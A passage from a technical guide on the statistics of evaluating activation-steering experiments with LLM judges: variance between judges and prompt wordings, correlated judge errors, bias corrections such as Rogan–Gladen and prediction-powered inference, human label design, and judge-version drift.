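In Kishore's simulation, four gradings spread over two models and two wordings did much better than five gradings by one model with one wording. The repeated gradings by a single model and wording still had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93, which most researchers would consider excellent. Agreement was high because the model and wording did not vary. Kishore chose the variances for the simulation, so the example illustrates the method but is not evidence about real judges.

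### Measuring the difference between arms

A steering study measures the difference between two arms, so different variances matter most. A judge's general severity cancels out of that difference, but disagreement between judges about the size of the gap does not. The judge-by-arm variance measures this disagreement, and the prompt-by-arm variance measures the same kind of disagreement between prompt wordings. The chosen judge's error in estimating the gap is a fixed bias of the kind described in the previous section, though it behaves like random error across all the judges the team might have chosen.

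*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) shows how much judges can differ in this way. Five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, and the same five scored the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows the results for two of the answering models.

| Judge | Gemini 3 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 7.87 | 0.15 |
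| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.98 | 8.71 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.20 | 6.90 | 1.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.88 | 8.58 | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.68 | 7.26 | 1.42 |

All five judges prefer Gemini's answers, but the largest score difference is more than nine times the smallest. The standard deviation of the five differences is 0.62 points. Judges may differ less on factual correctness, because it depends less on taste than conversation quality does and because two of these five judges were grading their own answers.

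For a steering study, the standard error of the measured effect is approximately

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_J^2}{n_J} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{n_P} + \sigma_Q^2}$$

where $\sigma_J$ is the standard deviation, across judges, of the difference they see between the arms, and $\sigma_P$ is the same for prompts. The numbers of judges and prompts are $n_J$ and $n_P$. The last term, $\sigma_Q$, is the error from using a limited number of questions, and it halves when the team asks four times as many.

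Suppose $\sigma_J$ is 4 percentage points, $\sigma_Q$ is 2 points, and wording makes no difference. The standard error with one judge is then $\sqrt{16 + 4} = 4.5$ points. It falls to $\sqrt{16/4 + 4} = 2.8$ points with four independent judges who each grade all the answers.

| Judges | Questions | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original number | 4.5 |
| 1 | Four times as many | 4.1 |
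| 1 | Unlimited | 4.0 |
| 4 | Original number | 2.8 |
| 4 | Four times as many | 2.2 |

With a single judge, adding questions cannot bring the standard error below 4 points. A steering effect of 6 points would be 1.3 standard errors with one judge and 2.1 with four, so only the four-judge result would be statistically significant at the 5% level.

Nobody appears to have measured $\sigma_J$ for steered factual answers, but 4 points is plausible. In Crayton's audit of six prompts, three automatic graders measured the same three prompt effects, and their estimates had standard deviations of 4.0, 2.3 and 1.5 points.

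The number of judges a team needs depends on the size of the effect it wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 6 points, the standard error must be about 2.1 points. With the original questions, the team would need 28 independent judges, because the questions alone contribute a standard error of 2 points. With four times as many questions, it would need five. In this example, a team should therefore add judges first, then add questions once the judges are no longer the largest source of error.

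### The ceiling for a single judge

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this limit using 350,000 judgments on four sets of questions. It treats the systems under comparison as the object of measurement, which makes it the closest published equivalent to an analysis of steering arms. Most of the design used 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompts), nine judges and three gradings of every answer on a scale from 0 to 5.

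If $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between systems and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ the system-by-judge variance, the reliability of one judge with unlimited questions is

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

With the six judges that were current models, this ceiling ranged from 0.798 on MT-Bench to 0.929 on a set of questions that Anand had selected for telling systems apart. On MT-Bench, a single judge could not reach 0.80, a common target, with any number of questions, but five judges could reach it with 30 questions.

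One good judge is often enough to rank systems that differ widely. Neighbouring steering strengths are much harder to separate because the real differences are smaller, so the same disagreement between judges makes up a larger share of the variance. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, differences between systems accounted for 1.9–4.2% of the variance in scores on three of the four question sets.

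More data can make a single judge's result more misleading. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used three judges, each with five prompts, to score 4,676 pairs of chatbot replies. Messing then simulated studies with only one judge and one prompt, and counted how often their 95% confidence intervals contained the average over all the judges and prompts. With 2,000 pairs, only 78% did, because the intervals had narrowed around the result of one particular judge and prompt.

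### Grading the same answer again

Repeated grading removes only the variation between runs of the same judge. In Sunkavalli's essay audit, nine of the twelve judges needed only one grading of each Portuguese essay to reach a dependability of 0.80, meaning that 80% of the variance in a judge's scores would reappear if the same judge graded again. The other three needed two.

The scores were stable but not accurate. Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.80 with only one grading, but the average of its three gradings still typically differed from the human scores by 243 points out of 1,000. On three of the four sets of English essays, the best judge came no closer to a trained rater than a second trained rater did.

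On the 1,000-point scale, the published variances were 4,048 for differences in severity between judges, 3,471 for disagreements between judges about particular essays, 1,877 for repeated grading, and 245 for judges being stricter on some essay topics than on others. One score from a randomly chosen judge therefore has a standard deviation of 98 points around the average that all such judges would give. Ten gradings by the same judge would reduce this to 89 points and one grading by each of ten judges would reduce it to 31, but neither would remove an error that all the judges share.

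Much of the run-to-run variation also comes from the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Sunkavalli used a temperature of 0.7, repeated some of the grading at 0, and found that temperature accounted for 38–100% of the variation, depending on the judge. Setting the temperature to 0 therefore makes a judge look more reliable without necessarily making it more correct.

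In a steering study, averaging over questions already removes most of the noise from repeated gradings. Suppose repeated gradings disagree on 5% of answers. With 817 questions per arm, this noise adds a standard deviation of only 0.8 points to the measured effect. If the 2 points in the worked example include this noise, grading every answer five times would lower the single judge's standard error from 4.47 to 4.42 points.

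Repeated gradings also need to be checked to make sure each one is a new response. Anand found that the service passing requests to the models was caching responses, so 99.8% of repeat requests initially returned a copy of the first response. This would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

### What a jury of correlated judges is worth

A team may instead take the majority verdict of repeated gradings. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested this in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, drawing every vote from the same model at a temperature of 0.7. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of replies designed to mislead judges, the errors of repeated votes correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and at 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

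A formula from survey statistics converts such a correlation into an effective number of independent votes. If $k$ votes have errors that correlate at $r$ on average, they carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k - 1)r}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.95, five votes are worth 1.04, and a hundred are worth 1.05. However many votes a team adds, the effective number can't exceed $1/r$.

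Different models share fewer errors, but still many. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority answer counted as correct. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine votes carried only as much information as 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6.

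The panel was right on 72.0% of these items, and its best member on 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best member was clearly more accurate, at 84.2% against the panel's 77.7%. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the first set, and a unanimous verdict was right only 90.9% of the time. People also disagreed on many of these items, so some of the answers counted as shared errors may be defensible readings. Short factual questions should cause less disagreement.

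The errors of more accurate judges are not necessarily more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two replies. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. These judges' errors correlated at 0.21, giving 3.5 effective votes. Three frontier models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, giving 1.4 effective votes.

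Despite its small effective number of votes, the frontier panel reached the right majority verdict on 93.3% of pairs, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven models that had 3.8 effective votes. The effective number measures how much independent evidence the votes add, and a panel of weaker judges can have a high effective number and still be less accurate.

Treating every vote as a separate observation can also make a result look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs from one category and tested whether the ten judges significantly favoured the reply that the reference labels preferred. The result was significant in 79% of samples when all 1,000 votes were counted as independent, but in only 52% when each pair was treated as one observation. A steering team with ten judges and 817 questions should average the verdicts on each answer before comparing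 the arms, so that the sample size is 817 rather than 8,170.

### Correlated errors about the arms

All these correlations concern errors on individual items. In a steering study, it also matters whether judges misjudge the difference between the arms in the same way. Two judges may grade different answers incorrectly and still both be too lenient towards steered ones.

Suppose each judge in the worked example estimates that difference with an error of 4 points, and these errors correlate at 0.5. Four judges are then equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and the standard error is $\sqrt{16/1.6 + 4} = 3.7$ points, compared with 2.8 if the judges' errors were independent. With unlimited judges it would still be 3.5.

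The differences among the judges would also understate the panel's error, because the error they share shifts all their scores in the same direction. The judges would differ from one another by only 2.8 points, and a team that used this figure as $\sigma_J$ would calculate a standard error of 2.4 points when the true one is 3.7. Estimating the shared error requires trusted labels.

Kishore's tutorial simulates models that all reward longer texts more than the human raters do, by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. The average score over three models and four wordings still has a generalizability coefficient of 0.93 and correlates with the human scores at 0.88. The shared error raises the coefficient because it spreads out the texts' scores. Kishore detects it only by checking whether the gap between the models' scores and the human scores grows with length.

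### How much the wording matters

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested judges with trivial changes to the grading prompt. They made three variants of each prompt by adding typing errors, inserting line breaks or replacing a few words with synonyms. Seven models then graded the same material with each version at a temperature of 0. The analysis used the graded response model, a relative of the Rasch model:

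$$P(\text{score} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_w(q - b_{wk})}}$$

Here $q$ is the answer's quality, $b_{wk}$ is the quality at which a judge using wording $w$ gives a score of $k$ or more half the time, and $a_w$ is how sharply that wording separates good answers from bad ones.

Choi and colleagues used the fitted model to calculate how widely quality varies among answers that received the same score, and how much that spread changes between prompt wordings. They required a change of at most 10% and a reliability of at least 0.70. No judge met both standards on every criterion, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash met both on the correctness of an assistant's replies. More detailed instructions generally helped. When GPT-4o rated how natural a dialogue sounded, they reduced the change from 28% to 10%, and adding step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 1%.

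Even trivial edits can therefore affect a judge of correctness, but this measure provides little information about steering. It could miss a wording that makes the judge slightly stricter on every answer, and it does not test whether a wording affects one arm more than another.

Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark suggests that the effect of prompt wording depends mostly on the judge. Three judges assessed 141 responses using several wordings. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the benchmark's average score, wording alone for less than 0.5%, and differences in how wording affected each judge for another 12.4%. These shares can't be applied directly to a steering effect, because a judge's general severity largely cancels when two arms are compared, and because Messing did not estimate how judges' preferences varied between the systems they graded.

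The measured effect of prompt wording can depend on which wordings are counted as equivalent. In a separate test on multiple-choice questions, Messing found that four wordings of the question prompt accounted for 2.7% of the variance. Including a fifth would have raised the share to 70%, because it left out the instruction to answer with a letter and many responses were cut off. Likewise, the fire-safety prompt that also asked for comprehensiveness would not count as a rewording of one that asks only for correctness.

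### Reliability figures that describe the answers

Some reliability statistics need neither trusted labels nor a second judge, but they can miss a judge's errors. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* examines KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist separate better answers from worse ones. On short science answers, KR-20 was 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free verdicts.

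KR-20 depends mainly on how much the answers differ in quality. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, it rose from 0.01 when the answers were equally good on average to 0.68 when they varied widely. Like correlation and kappa, KR-20 can therefore fall simply because steering makes the answers more alike. The paper makes the same objection to the 0.70 reliability threshold that Choi and colleagues use.

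A study that uses one judge with one prompt cannot isolate the variance due to the judge. For teams without trusted labels, the paper proposes having the judge grade the same answers with several wordings of the prompt. This works even if the judge always gives the same verdicts when a prompt is repeated. Three wordings are too few for a precise estimate. In simulated studies of a judge whose dependability across wordings was about 0.87, 90% of the estimates fell between 0.67 and 0.99. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings.

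The same problem affects estimates of $\sigma_J$. If four judges' measured steering effects have a standard deviation of 4 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 14.9 points.

### Getting more from the same number of gradings

A study can use several judges without increasing the number of gradings. Zhu and colleagues assign judges in rotation, so that each answer gets one grading and every judge grades an equal share. To test this, they repeatedly drew five gradings per MT-Bench question and ranked the five models. The top model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of draws with a single judge and in 20% with rotation.

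In a steering study, the same judge should grade both arms' answers to a given question, so that its general severity cancels when the arms are compared. In the worked example, dividing the questions among four independent judges would give a standard error of about 2.8 points with no more gradings than one judge would need. A small pilot in which every judge grades the same answers would still help estimate how much the judges disagree.

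Beyond a few judges and prompts, additional gradings reduce error much less. For the safety benchmark, Messing's D-study predicts that using three judges with three prompts, rather than one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many gradings. Using the same three judges with five prompts and eight repeated gradings would cut it by only another 5% and require 120 times as many gradings as the original design.

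Improving the grading rules may help more than adding judges. Anand compared a general scoring rubric with MT-Bench's own procedure, which uses a scale from 1 to 10 and supplies reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. With 30 questions, the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.80 fell from 18 with the general rubric to 3 with MT-Bench's procedure. The two procedures differed in several ways, so the reference answers may not account for the whole reduction.

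Asking judges which of two answers is better reduced their disagreement further and raised the single-judge ceiling to 0.986. But an answer shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often than the same answer shown second. A team that compares steered and unsteered answers this way has to grade every pair in both orders, or order alone could have a larger effect than the steering vector.

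## Can a sample of human-checked answers correct the result?

Trusted human labels can remove an error that all the judges share, which adding more judges cannot do. A team can have the judge grade every answer, have people check a sample, and use that sample to correct the judged result. The correction is reliable only if the sample includes answers from each arm. Measuring an effect of a few points usually takes hundreds of labels.

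### Working back from the judge's pass rate

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Rogan and Gladen published a simple correction in 1978. The judge's pass rate is $r = (1 - Sp) + Jp$, where $p$ is the true share of correct answers, so solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{r + Sp - 1}{J}$$

In the earlier example of a false gain, half the answers in each arm were correct and the judge's sensitivity was 95% in both. Its specificity was 90% for unsteered answers and 75% for steered ones. The table shows the corrected results for three choices of error rates. Differences are calculated before rounding.

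| Estimate of accuracy | Unsteered | Steered | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, uncorrected | 52.5% | 60.0% | +7.5 |
| Corrected with each arm's own error rates | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Corrected with pooled error rates | 45.2% | 54.8% | +9.7 |
| Corrected with the unsteered arm's error rates | 50.0% | 58.8% | +8.8 |

Pooling the two arms gives a specificity of 82.5% and a $J$ of 0.775. The correction then divides the 7.5-point difference by 0.775, which would be appropriate if the difference were real and the judge's errors had shrunk it. Here, the pooled correction gives an estimate further from the truth than no correction at all.

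The method requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in the labelled set and the arm it corrects. The share of correct answers can differ between the two. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* confirms this with a simulated test set that was 50% correct and labelled sets that were 25% to 75% correct. The estimate stayed unbiased, but the simulation kept the judge's error rates the same in both sets, and steering can change those rates.

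### Subtracting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, needs no estimate of sensitivity or specificity. It takes the judge's pass rate on all the answers and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled ones:

$$\hat{p} = \hat{r} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(\text{verdict}_i - \text{label}_i)$$

Here $m$ is the number of labelled answers, and verdicts and labels are 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The average error is the judge's net leniency, which is 2.5 points in the unsteered arm and 10 in the steered arm. Subtracting each arm's average error from its judged accuracy gives 50% for both.

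PPI requires the labelled answers to be a random sample from the arm, but makes no assumption about how the judge errs. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the approach as accepting that judges are biased and correcting the bias statistically, instead of trying to build a better judge. Each arm needs its own correction. Subtracting the unsteered arm's 2.5 points from both arms would leave the false gain at 7.5 points.

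A refinement called PPI++ also adjusts how much weight the judge's verdicts get. With pass-or-fail verdicts and a large sample, this amounts to estimating the share of correct answers among those the judge passed and among those it failed, then averaging the two shares, weighted by the judge's overall pass and fail rates. In the steered arm, 79.2% of passed answers and 6.25% of failed ones are correct, so the estimate is 0.60 × 79.2% + 0.40 × 6.25% = 50%. If the judge were no better than chance, both shares would be the same and the estimate would be the average of the human labels.

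### How wide the interval is

The corrected result is uncertain because the team has a limited number of judged answers and a limited number of labels. For the Rogan–Gladen correction, the variance of one arm's estimate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + \frac{(1-p)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \frac{p^2\,Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of judged answers, $m_0$ the number of labelled incorrect answers and $m_1$ the number of labelled correct ones. Grading more answers reduces only the first term. A low $J$ makes all three larger.

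The next table gives 95% margins of error for the difference between the arms. Each arm has 817 answers that only the judge grades, plus 100 or 400 labelled ones. The calculation treats the arms as independent.

| Method | 100 labels per arm | 400 labels per arm |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | ±4.8 points | ±4.8 points |
| Labels alone, ignoring the judge | ±13.9 | ±6.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, own error rates | ±13.0 | ±8.5 |
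| PPI | ±10.3 | ±6.6 |
| PPI++ | ±9.3 | ±5.3 |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest, but it runs from 2.7 to 12.3 points when the true difference is zero. With 100 labels per arm, every corrected interval centred on zero would still include a gain of 7.5 points. With 400, all except the Rogan–Gladen interval would exclude that gain. Rogan–Gladen does worse than the labels alone here because it uses them only to measure the judge's errors, not to estimate the arm's accuracy directly.

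Both arms usually use the same questions, so comparing the answers question by question can narrow these margins. Even so, 400 labels per arm would be too few to measure a gain of 2 or 3 points.

A confidence interval that treats the estimated correction as exact will be far too narrow. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiments on chatbot replies, such intervals contained the true value only 15–52% of the time instead of the intended 95%. They raised coverage to 93–99% by using a bias-corrected estimate and a bootstrap, which redraws the data many times and refits the correction each time. When only 5% of 1,000 answers had labels, uncertainty about the correction made up about 90% of the total variance.

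### When two models share a calibration set

Labelling every arm is expensive, so a team may want to label one arm and reuse the judge's error rates for the others. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied what happens when two models share a calibration set in this way. If the judge's true sensitivity and specificity for the corrected model differ from the borrowed ones by $\Delta Se$ and $\Delta Sp$, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of its accuracy is wrong by

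$$\frac{p\,\Delta Se - (1-p)\,\Delta Sp}{J_{\text{borrowed}}}$$

In the example, applying the unsteered arm's error rates to the steered arm gives 0.5 × 0.15/0.85 = 0.088, or 8.8 points, which is the false gain in the first table.

Fiedler first simulated two models whose accuracy differed by 5 points. The judge's sensitivity equaled its specificity for each model. In one set of simulations, the judge's $J$ was 0.05 higher for one model than for the other. Shared calibration became less accurate as overall $J$ fell, because dividing by a smaller $J$ magnified the mismatch. In another set, $J$ was fixed at 0.3 for one model and rose for the other. When the second model's $J$ reached 0.6, the shared correction was more biased than the raw grades and its intervals contained the true difference less often. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections avoided much of this bias but were often too imprecise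 to be useful. PPI++ intervals based on labels from both models contained the true difference close to 95% of the time.

Fiedler then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judges read each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether it led to the right answer. The benchmark's answer key supplied the true labels. Fiedler set aside a third of the questions for calibration, and the shared correction used only Qwen's labels from that third. These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge, where differences are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

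| Subject | $J$ for Gemma | $J$ for Qwen | True difference | Raw grades | Rogan–Gladen, shared | Rogan–Gladen, separate | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Law | 0.14 | 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | 0.34 | 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.4 |

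In biology, Gemma was more accurate than Qwen, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). The judge passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, so a correction based on Qwen treated too many of Gemma's rejected answers as wrong. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the shared correction also reversed the ranking, putting Gemma 21.8 points behind.

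In biology, the difference in $J$ was a clear warning against sharing the correction, at −0.29 with Mistral Large and with an interval that excluded zero. In mathematics, the interval included zero, running from −0.25 to +0.02, but the shared correction still produced a confident difference between two almost equally accurate models. A non-significant difference in $J$ is therefore weak evidence that sharing is safe.

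Even with separate labels, the Rogan–Gladen interval in biology ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points narrowly excluded the true value. All these results come from one random split of the questions, so an unlucky sample may partly explain the errors. In law, the raw grades gave almost exactly the right difference, but only because the judge overrated both models by a similar amount.

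Fiedler also proves that PPI++ cannot correct the result when two models share a calibration set. If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, their pass rates differ by $J$ times the difference in their accuracy. Any method that uses one model's labels to correct the other's pass rate must therefore divide by $J$, and PPI++ with this adjustment becomes the Rogan–Gladen formula.

Applying these results to steering is an inference, because Fiedler compared different models and used judges that had no reference answer and a low $J$. The two arms of a steering study come from the same model, so they may differ less, at least under mild steering. Strong steering could make them differ more.

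### When the judge saves few labels

A team with 400 labels could report the average label in each arm, so a correction is worthwhile only if it gives a narrower interval. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* calculates that, when sensitivity and specificity are equal, the Rogan–Gladen method can do this only if $J$ exceeds about 0.71, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers. With both at 90%, the method gives a narrower interval than the labels alone only for models that are right between 17% and 83% of the time. None of seven judges met the paper's condition on votes from Chatbot Arena, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

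Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, measured how many labels a judge saves. They had eight models judge one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model. Using the judge reduced the number of labels needed in only six pairs, and in none on a benchmark that combines text and images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it as a judge would take four times as many labels as checking a random sample directly. Most of GPT-5.5's answers were correct, so a judge that accepted every answer would also have been right most of the time.

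By the same formula, the judge in the false-gain example would reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of 2.7 in the unsteered arm but only 1.2 in the steered arm, where the correction matters most.

A poor judge does less harm with PPI++, which gives such a judge little weight. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, PPI++ has no higher variance than PPI, and that PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals were 76–96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35–44 with PPI and 27–30 with PPI++. But the 41 to 49 labels alone would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide, so these judges, with $J$ between 0.14 and 0.46, seem to have added nothing.

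Landesberg and Narayan's method, Causal Judge Evaluation, uses the judge's numerical score, which keeps more information than a pass-or-fail verdict, and it avoids dividing by $J$. On pairs of chatbot replies with an average $J$ of 0.41, its margin of error was ±1.5 points, compared with ±13.6 for Rogan–Gladen.

It did much worse in the test described earlier, where the balance of labels differed between the calibration and test sets. Its estimate was 14 points too low, while Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below one point. Calibrating on labels from the steered arm avoids this problem.

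When there are few human labels, another option is to rule out implausible error rates for the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates accuracy and the judge's error rates together, but keeps each error rate within a range suggested by the labels. This adds some bias but lowers variance, and it reduced mean squared error by up to 9%. In a steering study, the bias could differ between arms, so the gain in precision may not carry over to the measured effect.

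Arawjo tested the PPI correction in significance tests rather than single estimates. Across thousands of simulated comparisons with no true difference, nine kinds of corrected test kept false positives near the intended rate, while tests on the raw judge scores did not. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 labels, because PPI can do worse than the labels alone when there are very few. Measuring a typical steering effect takes far more than 15.

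### Which answers to label

The simplest design is to label a random sample of answers from each arm. A team can instead label equal numbers of answers that the judge passed and failed, to make sure it sees enough of both, but it must then weight each label by the number of answers it represents.

Suppose the judge passed 60% of the answers in the steered arm, and a team labels 100 that it passed and 100 that it failed. On average, 79 of the passed answers and 6 of the failed ones would be correct. Because the sample contains too many failed answers, the unweighted totals would give an accuracy of 43% instead of the true 50%, and a specificity of 82% instead of the true 75%. Epidemiologists call this verification bias. Weighting the passed answers by 0.60 and the failed ones by 0.40 removes it.

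Labelling equal numbers of answers from each grade is also slightly inefficient. In this example, the weighted estimate has a margin of ±5.1 points, while 200 answers chosen at random and analysed with PPI++ would give ±4.8. Choi, Kuai and colleagues found a larger loss of precision when they grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.6 points when each group received the same number and 2.5 when larger groups received more. A steering team should be careful about using a third of its labels on a rare grade such as "not attempted".

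Dividing the labels among steering strengths also makes each estimate less precise. With 400 labels spread over five strengths, each strength has 80, and the PPI margin for the accuracy at one strength is about ±9 points. Concentrating labels on the unsteered arm and the strength used for the main claim is usually better, with smaller samples elsewhere to catch large failures. If the team reports an average over several strengths, it should weight each strength's estimate by that strength's share of the answers. For more complicated designs, each label's weight is one divided by the probability of selecting that answer for labeling.

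### Errors in the trusted labels

All these methods treat the human labels as true. If people mislabel 6% of correct answers and 6% of incorrect ones in both arms, their $J$ is 0.88 and a true gain of 10 points will appear as 8.8. Errors that differ between the arms are more serious. If steered answers are more persuasive, people might accept 10% of incorrect steered answers but only 4% of incorrect unsteered ones. If half the answers in each arm are incorrect, this difference creates a false gain of 3 points, which collecting more labels will not remove.

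Blinding helps to prevent this. The labellers should receive answers from all arms in random order, without being told the arm, the steering strength or the judge's verdict. They may still recognise steered text by its loops or odd phrasing, so the team should decide in advance how to handle such cases. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which corrected two datasets of sentences translated into formal logic, went further by withholding the outputs of the models under evaluation from its annotators, so that no model's style of reasoning could influence the corrections. A steering team could do the same by checking its reference answers before generating any steered text.

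Blinding does not stop a labeller who believes a popular misconception from marking it as correct. Labellers should look up each claim and record the source, especially on a benchmark like TruthfulQA. They should also check sources beyond the dataset's answer list, which can be incomplete or out of date, as in the trivia study by Feng and colleagues.

A second independent labeller catches many of the remaining mistakes. If each person mislabels 5% of answers and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on 9.5% and make the same mistake on 0.25%. A third person can then settle the disagreements using the sources. Shared misconceptions make joint mistakes more common, so agreement doesn't prove that a label is right. *JABER* (2026), a quality-control method for labels from people and models, therefore treats agreement as possible evidence of either a correct label or a shared bias.

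Double labelling also halves the number of answers a team can check with the same labelling effort. In the worked example, going from 400 labelled answers per arm to 200 would widen the PPI margin from ±6.6 to ±8.0 points. One compromise is to double-label a random part of the sample and use it to estimate how often the labellers err.

A fair recheck of the human labels includes both those that disagree with the judge and a random sample of those that agree. If researchers recheck only the disagreements, and there are two possible labels, any change makes the human label match the judge's, so measured agreement can only rise. Mistakes that the person and the judge share also stay in the data.

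### Anchors and changes in the judge

In the essay audit, Sunkavalli used human-scored anchor essays to estimate each judge's average error and subtract it. The judges' uncorrected scores typically differed from the human scores by 191 points out of 1,000. Ten anchors reduced the difference to 167, thirty to 162 and a hundred to 160. The best of the more flexible corrections reduced it to 154, but one overfitted and gave 178. A fixed set of anchors can also show whether the judge has changed.

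The correction removed the judges' overall severity but not their disagreements with people about particular essays. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the correction and 10% afterwards. But wrong passes rose from 1% to 16%, so the judge still misclassified about a quarter of the essays. A corrected average can therefore be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong, which matters if a steering team later analyses single answers.

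Sunkavalli also compared older and newer versions of the same judges. All five changes were larger than chance would explain.

| Change of judge | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The changes went in both directions, even within the Sonnet family, so nobody could have predicted the next change from the last. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between grading two equally good groups of students, the second group would appear 133 points worse. Correcting each version separately with 100 anchors removed this false decline on average, with a margin of about ±13 points.

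Detecting a change takes fewer essays than correcting it. Grading the same 20 essays with both versions detected each of the four larger changes at least 86% of the time, while the 19-point change needed about 100 essays. Sunkavalli also had every judge grade 12 fixed essays at three points during the study, which revealed that the provider had withdrawn access to Sonnet 4 partway through.

A steering team can do the same by regrading stored answers whenever the judge, its prompt or its provider changes. Pass-or-fail verdicts contain less information than essay scores, so the team needs more anchors. If every changed verdict goes in the same direction, six changes are enough for significance at the 5% level. A set of 100 anchors could therefore detect a shift of about 6 percentage points, and 300 could detect one of about 2. If the anchors reveal a change, the team should regrade both arms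 with one version of the judge. Regrading costs little and needs no new labels unless the team also corrects the judge's errors.

The anchors should include steered answers at several strengths, because an update could change how the judge treats repetitive text without affecting its verdicts on ordinary answers. Even a varied set tests the judge only on the kinds of text it contains. Suppose a team uses unsteered anchors and then tests the vector from the worked example. The judge grades the anchors as before, with a specificity of 90%, but its specificity on the new steered answers is 75%. The anchors correctly show that the judge hasn't changed, but the false gain of 7.5 points remains. A new vector, layer or strength that changes the text therefore needs its own random sample of labeled answers.

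## Do coherence filters or exact-answer scoring avoid the problem?

Human labels for every new vector and strength are expensive, so many teams try to do without them. Some discard the damaged answers that a judge is most likely to misgrade. Others replace the judge with multiple-choice accuracy, answer probabilities or a match with a known answer. Each approach removes some errors, but steering also affects which answers pass a filter and the form of the answers.

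### How teams filter incoherent text

A coherence filter needs a separate score for whether an answer makes sense. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a study of fine-tuned models, used a judge to score coherence from 0 to 100 and excluded answers below a threshold. The aim is sensible because a judge can give nonsense, even endlessly looping text, a high score for the behaviour being measured.

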